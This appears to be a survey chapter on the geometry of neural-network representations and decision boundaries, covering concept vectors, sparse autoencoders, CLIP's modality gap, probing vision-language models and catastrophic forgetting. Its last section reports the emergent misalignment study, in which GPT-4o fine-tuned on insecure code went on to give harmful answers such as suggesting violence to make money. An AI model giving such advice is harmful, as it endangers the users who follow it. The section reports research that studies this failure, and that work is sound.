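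If one vector leads from a first digit to a second and another leads from the second to a third, their sum should resemble the vector from the first to the third. This was also true much more often of boundary vectors.

The method finds the gap between two groups of activations, which may not be where the network's logits are equal. It can also have too little data. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, there were fewer pairs in later layers, so each vector depended on fewer local normals.

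Both kinds of vector assume that a flat cut can divide the two concepts (separability) and that a single vector can capture most of what a concept means (homogeneity). Suppose one concept has activations at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the other lies inside this ring, at half the distance from the centre. The local normals to the boundary form two opposite pairs and cancel out, so no single vector describes the boundary.

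Walker tested the assumptions with measures from topology. Vectors influenced the logits less where the boundary was more complicated, and generally influenced them more where the concepts' activations were evenly structured. These correlations come from one small network and digits that were easy to separate, so they are weak evidence about concepts that badly violate either assumption.

### Borders between linear pieces

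A single direction also does not account for the ReLU units in later layers. Doubling a layer's activations can switch these units on or off, whereas in a linear network without offsets it would double every logit and leave the label unchanged. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar until the network labelled it a cheetah.

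"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing activations by the linear pieces, or polytopes, that they fall into. Each piece has a code with a 1 for every unit in the later layers that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Neighbouring pieces differ in one digit, so inputs with similar codes go through similar calculations. The researchers grouped inputs by how many digits their codes differed by. In GPT2-small, an early language model, this grouped "http" with "https" in an early layer and different expressions for groups of medical patients in a later one. Clustering the activations themselves also gave groups that mostly had a single meaning, whereas individual units often have several. One unit in an image network responded to both dog noses and metal poles.

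The polytope lens predicts that more borders between pieces lie between activations with different meanings than between activations with the same meaning. To test this, Black and colleagues counted the digits that differ between the codes of two activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. If the codes 10110 and 10011 belong to activations four units apart, the density is 2/4, or 0.5 borders per unit of distance. They divided by distance because activations for images of different categories are further apart, so more borders would lie between them anyway.

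In a trained image network, the density was higher between images of different categories than between images of the same category. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output. An untrained network didn't show this difference.

Another prediction was only partly right. If the borders mark where a direction changes its meaning, labels should change where borders are dense. Scaling the activations down crossed a dense shell of borders, but scaling them up often changed the label where borders were sparse. Many directions found by a standard method also kept one meaning across many pieces, which supports the linear view.

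Nanda objected that transformers apply layer normalisation whenever a layer reads the activations. This rescales the whole vector by a factor that depends on everything the model is currently representing. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move the activations into a different piece, so training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful pieces.

The authors replied that this seemed reasonable, but that a network can have both. If every cut passed through the origin, rescaling activations would never move them into a different piece, and each piece would amount to a set of directions. They added that the layers are still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to include the nonlinear steps. Nanda answered that the linear view already allows for this, because in that view those steps turn meaningful directions into new ones. Nanda also noted that even an untrained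 ReLU network divides its space into pieces. The existence of pieces is therefore no evidence for the polytope lens. The difference in density is some evidence, though a small difference doesn't make the pieces a better unit of explanation than directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and concepts as sets

Probes and concept vectors require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

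a = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Va + d.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(a₁ + a₂ + …), where the second term penalises using many features at once. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary.

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activation vectors and compare it with the set on which a feature, or a group of features together, is active. They separate three levels of success:

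- A feature detects a concept if it is active on every example of the concept.
- It separates the concept if it is also inactive on all the other data observed.
- It approximates the concept if its active region also excludes the empty space around the concept, where new kinds of input might fall.

Take ten animals, each with a single activation x, and a feature that is active when x is above 3. The concept is "dog".

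| Animals | Activation x | In the observed data? | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dogs | 4, 5, 5.5, 6 | Yes | All four |
| Four cats | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 | Yes | None |
| Two bears | 9, 12 | No | Both |

The feature detects dogs and, on the eight observed animals, separates them. It doesn't approximate the concept, because its active region extends without limit and includes both bears. A second feature, active when x is below 7, would help, because the two features are active together only when x is between 3 and 7. If the first feature's threshold were lowered to 1.2, it would still detect every dog, but it would no longer separate the dogs because it would also include two cats.

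Zhang and colleagues prove when each level is possible. One feature can separate a concept only if the convex hull of its examples doesn't touch the hull of all the other data. If the bears had been in the observed data, the hull of the other animals would have run from 0 to 12 and covered the dogs, so no single feature could have separated the dogs. A group of features can separate a concept as long as no other data lie inside the concept's hull. The group can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if the concept is convex, because several flat cuts always enclose a convex region.

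Using groups of features also lets a network represent more concepts. If each concept uses k features, then representing C concepts without ambiguity takes at least about (k!·C)^(1/k) features. For a million concepts, the minimum is a million features if k is 1, but only about 1,400 if k is 2. Training may still not find suitable features.

The experiments used artificial clusters of points in a plane. They scored success by F1, which combines the share of active points that belong to the concept (P) with the share of the concept's points that are active (R):

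F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The dog feature scores 1 on the eight observed animals and 0.8 on all ten. No single feature could separate one of the clusters. The best single feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.41 on it, and a group of four scored 0.85. Adding a fifth feature to the group excluded most of the cluster and reduced the score to 0.09. The score was only 0.63 for a cluster that overlapped with three others.

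The group of features that best fits a concept may fit a different concept even better. Zhang and colleagues chose the best group of features for each concept, then checked which concept that group fitted best. It was a different concept in 69% of cases for the smallest autoencoders in this comparison and 10% for the largest. For overlapping concepts, the rate stayed between 20% and 31% even in the largest. Real concepts often overlap, so feature labels could be less reliable in language models than in these experiments, but we can't estimate how much less from experiments on points in a plane.

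### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features of sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circle appears to be irreducible. It lies in a plane, so it is linear in a broad sense, but it needs two dimensions.

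A flat boundary can still separate some groups of points on a circle. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction from the centre to Wednesday, Wednesday's coordinate is 1, its neighbours' are 0.62 and the other days' are lower, so a cut at 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. A flat cut can also separate the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but no flat cut in this plane separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days.

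If the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction can represent "one day later". With Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is still closest to Thursday, and its angle has shifted toward Wednesday instead of Friday.

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases like "early in the day" or "late in the day" shifted the activations toward the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved a sentence's activations along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each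 day's average and quickly between averages. The zones where the output changed little extended inward and outward from each average like the spokes of a wheel. This pattern fits seven wedge-shaped regions with fairly flat borders between them.

The stretches between days didn't seem to carry any meaning of their own:

- Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much.
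- Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by between one and two hours.
- Sentences that expressed doubt between two days moved the activations toward the centre along one day's spoke, not around the circle toward the other day.

An earlier 2026 study by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes in output along the circle, but they changed the activations close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the difference. Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes there. Their evidence is limited because the scores for the names of the days account for much, though not all, of the step pattern, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations that a model normally produces. Days are also discrete, so colours or temperatures might behave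 differently.

### Other curved representations

Lee and colleagues list further curved arrangements found in 2025, a spiral for numbers in three language models and another for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A 2024 study of GRUs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, found a sharper exception to flat boundaries. These networks stored the position of a token in concentric layers, like those of an onion. The boundary between two layers curves all the way round and has a different normal at every point, as in the ring where the local normals cancelled.

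Finding a curve in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it to calculate. Engels and colleagues changed the circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that Llama can arrange concepts such as days in a circle but still answer by ordinary base-10 addition. Other work from 2026 traces circular arrangements to statistical regularities in the training data, much as word statistics can explain how models arrange concept hierarchies.

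Sparse autoencoders can describe a curve with straight features, but each feature captures only part of it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a temperature curve on which one feature responds to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other. Someone who read the features one at a time would find two separate concepts and miss the scale that connects them. Goodfire therefore grouped features by how they activate together and recovered several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B.

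### Comparing the normals of many concepts

When flat boundaries separate concepts well, the angles between their normals can show how a model relates the concepts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe on OLMo-2 1B for each of six moral concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe separated 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral sentences. Nearly identical normals would mean that the model detects only that a text is about morality, while perpendicular normals would mean that it represents the six concerns as unrelated.

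The average cosine between the normals of two moral concepts was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six other concepts, such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, it was 0.013, or almost exactly a right angle. The moral concepts therefore share something that the others don't. The study had no comparison set of emotional but non-moral concepts, so what they share might be emotion rather than morality.

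The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The normals showed no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pair, care and sanctity, has one concept from each group. But the test could not have confirmed the prediction at the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. Six concepts can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of arising at random.

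The angles depend heavily on which sentences the probes contrast. When each of the six non-moral concepts had its own matched set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their normals was 0.013. It rose to 0.53 when all six shared the same neutral sentences, because every normal then included the difference between those sentences and everything else.

Another reason for caution comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who used differences of means in a larger model to compute directions from both the original dataset and an independent set of moral stories. Directions for the same moral concern had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets, while directions for different concerns within the original dataset had an average cosine of about 0.41 at the layer reported. These measurements come from different layers, and the directions from the stories are noisy because there were only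 five stories per concern. Even so, the choice of examples may have affected the directions more than the choice of moral concern did.

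## Models that combine images and text

In an ordinary classifier, training fixes the last layer's weights for each label. CLIP, which matches images with text, instead computes these weights from a written description, so anyone can add a category by typing its name.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a vector of length 1. The similarity of an image x and a text y is the dot product x·y, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the loss for a batch of N matching pairs. For image i it is

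−ln [exp(x_i·y_i / τ) / (exp(x_i·y_1 / τ) + … + exp(x_i·y_N / τ))].

This is the cross-entropy loss with the N captions of the batch as temporary categories. A second loss uses the N images as the categories for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training, because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the N² − N mismatched pairs apart. The temperature τ is a parameter that reached 1/100 by the end of CLIP's training, so the logits are 100 times the similarities.

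### A written label as a classifier

To sort images into categories, a user writes a text for each one, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the image. The boundary between two labels with text vectors t1 and t2 is the set of images that are equally similar to both:

x·t1 = x·t2, or x·(t1 − t2) = 0.

In the space of image vectors, the boundary between two labels is a flat surface halfway between their text vectors. Rewording a label changes its vector and moves the boundary, even though the image encoder stays the same.

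Suppose an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and two labels have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the image gets the second label. If rewording the second label changes its vector to (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the image falls to −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, and the image gets the first label. Measured from the first label's vector, the image lies at 53 degrees, and the rewording moves the boundary from 45 degrees to 63, past the image.

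In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried more than a hundred wordings of the ImageNet labels. They varied the synonyms for each category and the surrounding text, which in some versions was random words. The wording substantially affected accuracy. Users often average the vectors of several wordings so that the boundary depends less on any one of them.

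### Which results for fixed categories still apply

Much of the geometry of ordinary classifiers also applies to these models. The last step is linear, so the image vectors that get a given label form a convex region. Every image still gets one of the listed labels, even if it shows only static. Adding the label "none of these" doesn't catch every unfamiliar image, because an image gets this label only if its vector matches the phrase better than it matches the other labels. CLIP training can also give similar accuracy to ordinary classification. When Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet pictures with captions that contained only the category name in a fixed phrase, its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 48.7% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures.

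Other results do not carry over:

- The transformer versions of CLIP use smooth units and layer normalisation, so their input space doesn't divide into exact linear pieces.
- Confidence can't keep growing along a ray, because all vectors have length 1 and two logits can differ by at most 200. This limit is weak in practice. With two labels, a lead of 0.05 in similarity already gives a confidence of 0.993.
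- In an ordinary classifier, the optimal constant solution is each category's share of the training labels. CLIP's training data have no such shares for a list of categories that a user writes later.
- Neural collapse spaces the categories at equal angles and gathers the activations of each one around its own prototype. Text vectors need not be equally spaced, and images don't gather around the text that describes them.

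### The gap between images and texts

Liang and colleagues computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions. The image vectors and text vectors occupied completely separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart. They called this the modality gap, where a modality is a type of input such as image or text.

Their explanation starts with a "cone effect", in which the outputs of a deep network all point in roughly similar directions, even before training. In a randomly initialised ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the outputs for two different inputs was 0.99. When they randomly initialised the same network 25 times and gave it the same data each time, the outputs formed 25 separate cones. The outputs of two encoders therefore start out in separate regions, even if both encoders process the same kind of input.

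Training then preserves the gap between images and texts. At a temperature of 1/100, moving CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other increased the loss, but at higher temperatures closing the gap reduced the loss. In two models trained from scratch, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with the usual starting weights, and from 0.04 to 0.75 with starting weights that left almost no gap. Both the starting weights and the loss therefore contribute to the gap.

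Later work disputes some details of how the modality gap arises. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that a gap still appeared in an idealised setting without the causes proposed earlier, and attributed it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biases in the information the training data contain. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody has yet explained how the gap emerges.

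A gap doesn't necessarily affect classification. Adding the same vector g to every text adds x·g to all the scores of an image x, so their order stays the same. Adding g to every image can change their order, because it adds g·t to the score of each text t, and this amount varies between labels. Suppose the average image has a coordinate of 0.5 along the direction of the gap, and two labels have coordinates of −0.5 and −0.3. Subtracting this average from every image's coordinate raises the first label's score by 0.25 and the second's by 0.15, so images near the boundary switch to the first label.

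In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) measured this effect in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the centres. Subtracting the images' average coordinate along that direction changed 27% of the predicted labels, but accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because many of the changes corrected errors or replaced one wrong label with another. Subtracting the full average of each modality and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

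Removing the gap improved the ranking of search results in a collection that mixes images and texts, where the gap tends to sort results by modality before meaning. But for ordinary searches from text to image or image to text, deleting the gap direction and rescaling the vectors lowered the average recall from 0.85 to 0.71. Deleting the direction caused about half of this loss, and the rescaling caused the rest. Adjusting each result's score for the length of its vector before the rescaling brought recall back to 0.84.

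The size of the gap between image and text embeddings is a poor guide to how well a model works. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on several tasks by up to 2.4 points by changing the gap, but some tasks needed a larger gap and others a smaller one. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) compared ways of removing the gap and found that subtracting each distribution's average gave better recall than making the two distributions match, even though subtraction left them apart. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while accuracy followed a different pattern. Results also depend on whether researchers change the gap during training or afterwards. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites a study in which closing the gap during training particularly helped search between images and text but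 had no strong relation to classification accuracy.

### Whether CLIP extrapolates better

CLIP drew attention partly because it handled unusual images better than earlier classifiers. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6. To compare models with different overall accuracy, researchers use effective robustness,

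accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score,

where the expected value comes from a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If classifiers with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 63% on the shifted set, a model with 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the written labels used at test time and the contrastive loss. They found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP on the pairs, but it was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Rewording the labels also gave little or none beyond what a drop in accuracy would produce by itself. Earlier studies had shown that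 removing training images at random lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training images. To test this, researchers trained a network on about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs using SimCLR, which doesn't use text. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the photographs and captions. Captions therefore seem to help mainly by letting researchers train on varied images without labelling them by hand.

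Varied web data might also simply contain images like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in LAION, but up to 69% of those with near duplicates. For each test image, the researchers then found the most similar ImageNet training picture, deleted every web image that resembled the test image more closely than that picture did, and retrained CLIP. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions.

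| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million images | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Without 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Without 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Without 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right. Removing the closest images therefore reduced CLIP's 36-point advantage by about 5 points.

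However, this method deletes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles a test sketch, which left many other drawings in the training set. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a program to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. At least 6.4% of the cleaned training set, or about 12 million images, were still renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs selected by the program, and it did much worse on renditions. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated CLIP's ability to extrapolate.

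The two studies are compatible. CLIP doesn't need near copies of the test images, but it benefits from training on many images in the same style. If extrapolation means classifying kinds of input that are rare in training, much of CLIP's success on sketches isn't extrapolation. At least 7.9% of the LAION images in the follow-up were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's.

The 2023 study left open whether CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested such combinations by controlling which styles and categories appeared in training. More varied styles helped, but including a style did not always help CLIP recognise categories it had never seen in that style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*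 (2025) looked at concepts that appear together in real test images but not in the training data. How often the individual concepts appeared in the training data predicted how well CLIP handled the combinations.

Image generators can also fail to combine features in a new way after learning each one. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small generators on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. At first the generators produced circles like one of the trained kinds, usually the one that shared the more visible feature with the request. The researchers could produce small blue circles by changing the generators' internal activations before they could get them by request.

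### When the picture and the text disagree

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a handwritten note with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled the picture an iPod. Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so contrastive training probably rewards reading them. In most training pictures the object and the writing agree, so both features are useful. When they conflict, each moves the image vector toward a different label, and the one with the larger effect determines the answer.

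Chat models that accept images also learn from text which answers are likely, which is a further source of conflict. One example is the models that reported fire hydrants in street scenes that had none. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models often failed to attend to the relevant objects and relied heavily on expectations learned from text.

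The format of a question about an image can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Theodoridis and colleagues asked which of a truck's blinkers was on. Qwen3-VL, a small model from 2025, was correct every time when the prompt listed the possible answers and asked for a single word. When they left out the list and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", it was correct 52% of the time. Its accuracy on which side of the road a pedestrian was walking fell from 100% to 50%. Another model, VST-RL, scored 100% on the pedestrian question with both methods, so this sensitivity varies between models.

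### Missing information and unused information

In the driving study, Theodoridis and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why models that combine images and text fail on simple questions. These models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained linear probes on the activations of every layer in six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

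The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the models' answers and of probes on the last layer for objects 5 metres away. Guessing would give 20% for the number of barrels and 50% for the other questions.

| Question | InternVL3.5, answers | InternVL3.5, probe | Qwen3-VL, answers | Qwen3-VL, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 87.0 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.7 |
| How many barrels are there? | 74.2 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
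| Which blinker is on? | 50.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0 | 63.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50.0 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 75.0 |

The researchers distinguish perceptual failures from cognitive ones. They call the pedestrian's direction a perceptual failure because even the probe does poorly, so the last layer contains little information that a flat boundary can separate. They call the blinker a cognitive failure for InternVL3.5 because the probe is almost perfect, but the model's answers are no better than guessing. The model has the information but doesn't turn it into the right word.

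A badly placed boundary could produce the second kind. The last layer separates two words with a flat boundary, like any linear classifier. Suppose the activations (h1, h2) are (1, 3) when the left blinker is on and (−1, 3) when the right one is, and the score for "left" minus the score for "right" is h1 + h2. This difference is 4 for the first picture and 2 for the second, so the model answers "left" both times, although a probe that uses only h1 separates the pictures perfectly. Always giving the same answer would score exactly 50% on this test.

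Experiments that changed the activations support the idea that the models use these directions. In 26 of 31 usable cases, moving InternVL3.5's activations along the probe's direction switched the blinker in its description of the picture. The researchers tried shifts of several sizes and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, so a normal difference between pictures may still be too small to change the answer. They also found that tokens with similar meanings, such as "two" and "tw", can split the probability, leaving a wrong answer with the highest score. This explained some of the failures but not all.

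Information can also disappear on the way through the model. In the vision encoder, probes on the average of all the image patches found almost no information about blinkers. Probes did much better on nearby trucks when the left and right parts of the picture were averaged separately, so the information lay in the arrangement of the patches. The middle layers of the language model then converted it into a form that the simpler probe could read, but this conversion did not work for the bicycle's direction of movement. From 20 metres away, too little information about either remained even in the vision encoder.

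Probes trained on simulated pictures also worked on real photographs, with 82% to 98% accuracy on whether pedestrians were present and 62% to 90% on how many there were. The researchers did not test the other questions on photographs. They chose small models because these can run on a car's hardware. Much larger models may behave differently.

### How far similarity reaches

CLIP classifies by similarity, and a similarity score may carry useful information only over a limited range. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, study the simplest case. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they are closer than a distance ε, and 0 otherwise. Let b be the chance that a random item lies within ε of another. A system sees two random items and must say which is closer to a third. If exactly one lies within ε, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), it answers correctly. Otherwise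 it has to guess, so its accuracy is

½ + b − b².

In an identification task, the third item is identical to one of the other two. The system has to guess only if the non-matching item also lies within ε, so its accuracy is 1 − b/2.

| b | Judging which item is closer | Identifying the same item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 55% |

Up to b = 0.5, a wider range improves judgements of similarity but makes items easier to confuse, especially when there are more of them. At b = 0.5, identification accuracy falls to 47% for four items and 20% for ten. The researchers suggest that this is why models that combine images and text struggle with several objects at once. They also showed the trade-off in a network fine-tuned on bird photographs. The more its training emphasised how closely species are related, the worse it became at telling them apart.

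For larger models the evidence is less direct. Nurisso and colleagues placed four black shapes in the corners of a picture and asked Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL which was closest to a red cross. Accuracy fell once the cross was more than a certain distance away, and that distance differed between the models. But a cross far from every corner is also almost equally far from several of them, so the question becomes harder for any system that measures distance slightly imprecisely. A text-only test avoids this problem by asking language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell as that year moved away from both birth years, even though the difference between the two distances stayed the same. The team says it has found a limited range in large models but has not yet shown the trade-off itself in them.

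## What happens to boundaries when the training data change

Engineers usually retrain a network as they add examples and categories, or as the source of its inputs changes. Four kinds of change affect its boundaries in different ways.

| What changes | Everyday example | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | People use a plant-recognition app in winter after its training on summer photographs | The correct labels stay the same, but more inputs fall where training gave little guidance |
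| The frequency of categories | Spam rises from half of all email to nine tenths | The boundary with the fewest errors moves wherever the categories overlap |
| The meaning of a label | An airline lowers its limit for "overweight" bags from 23 kg to 20 kg | The intended boundary moves, and a 22 kg bag changes category |
| The network's activations | A photo app updates its face-recognition network, and the activations it stored earlier no longer match new ones | A boundary measured among the old activations is out of date, even if the labels stay the same |

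### How a change in frequency moves the boundary

Suppose two categories differ in one measurement, x. In the first category x follows a bell curve centred at 0, and in the second a bell curve centred at 4, both with a variance of 1. If the categories make up shares s₁ and s₂ of all objects, the Bayes classifier picks the second whenever

s₂·exp(−(x − 4)²/2) > s₁·exp(−x²/2).

Taking logarithms cancels the x² terms and leaves

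x > 2 − ln(s₂/s₁)/4.

When the two categories have equal shares, the logarithm is zero and the boundary is at 2. If the second category's share rises to 90%, the ratio is 9 and the boundary moves to 2 − ln(9)/4, or about 1.45. The same object at 1.8 then has an 80% chance of belonging to the second category, up from 31%.

Moving the boundary lowers the overall error rate from 2.3% to 1.2%. The error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.5% in the common category but rises from 2.3% to 7.3% in the rare one.

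If a network has learned the correct probabilities for two equally common categories, and the second becomes nine times as common as the first, the network does not need retraining. Adding ln 9, about 2.2, to the second category's logit puts the boundary in the right place. This assumes that objects within each category look the same as before. The assumption fails if, for example, spam became more common because spammers started writing a new kind of message.

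### Forgetting an earlier task

Training only on new categories is the extreme case of a change in frequency. As the share of the old categories falls to zero, ln(s₂/s₁) grows without limit, and the best boundary moves until every object is labeled as one of the new categories. The resulting loss of accuracy on the old categories is called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described around 1989.

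A loss of accuracy doesn't show what happened inside the network. Suppose cats originally had activations (2, 0) and dogs (−2, 0), and the last layer distinguished them by the sign of the first activation.

| After training on a new task | Cats | Dogs | Old boundary | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations have rotated | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | Fails | Separates them |
| The activations have merged | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Fails | Fails |

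To distinguish these cases, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) fits one linear probe before training on the new task and another afterwards, both with labelled examples from the old task. The drop in accuracy from the first probe to the second measures how much information the activations have lost. In the table, this drop would be zero for the rotated activations and 50 percentage points for the merged ones.

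Most of the loss seems to come from an outdated boundary. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023) trained networks on a long series of tasks and found little forgetting of earlier tasks when it refitted the last layer for them. The refitted layer's accuracy on a task jumped when the network learned that task, and stayed above its previous level during several later tasks. The network must therefore have kept some of what it learned from that task, rather than relying only on features learned for other tasks.

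Some information does disappear. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) split image collections into two successive tasks and used a linear formula to translate the later activations back into the earlier ones. In the table, a quarter turn would recover the original activations from the rotated ones, but nothing could recover them from the merged ones. Translation restored most of the probes' accuracy on the first task. Recovery was complete only for networks trained with Learning without Forgetting, a method that makes a network keep reproducing its old outputs while it learns. Some of the largest initial drops in accuracy occurred with plain gradient descent and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

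Replay, another common remedy, mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites an analysis in which very little replay was enough to protect the activations, but the last layer needed more. A few stored images may be enough to keep the activations of two categories apart, but not enough to show the last layer exactly where to put the boundary between them.

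Backward feature projection instead lets the activations change as long as a linear formula can recover the old ones. It therefore allows the activations to rotate but penalises changes that merge previously distinct ones. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) tested the method on CIFAR-10 divided into successive tasks, with room for 200 stored pictures. New probes were much more accurate after training with this method than after ordinary fine-tuning, and about as accurate as after training with DER++, a strong replay method. Combining it with DER++ improved accuracy further.

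### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a network's answers to questions unlike anything in the new data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

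*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports Betley's rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

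Betley and colleagues also trained on two control datasets. One had secure code for the same requests. In the other, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code.

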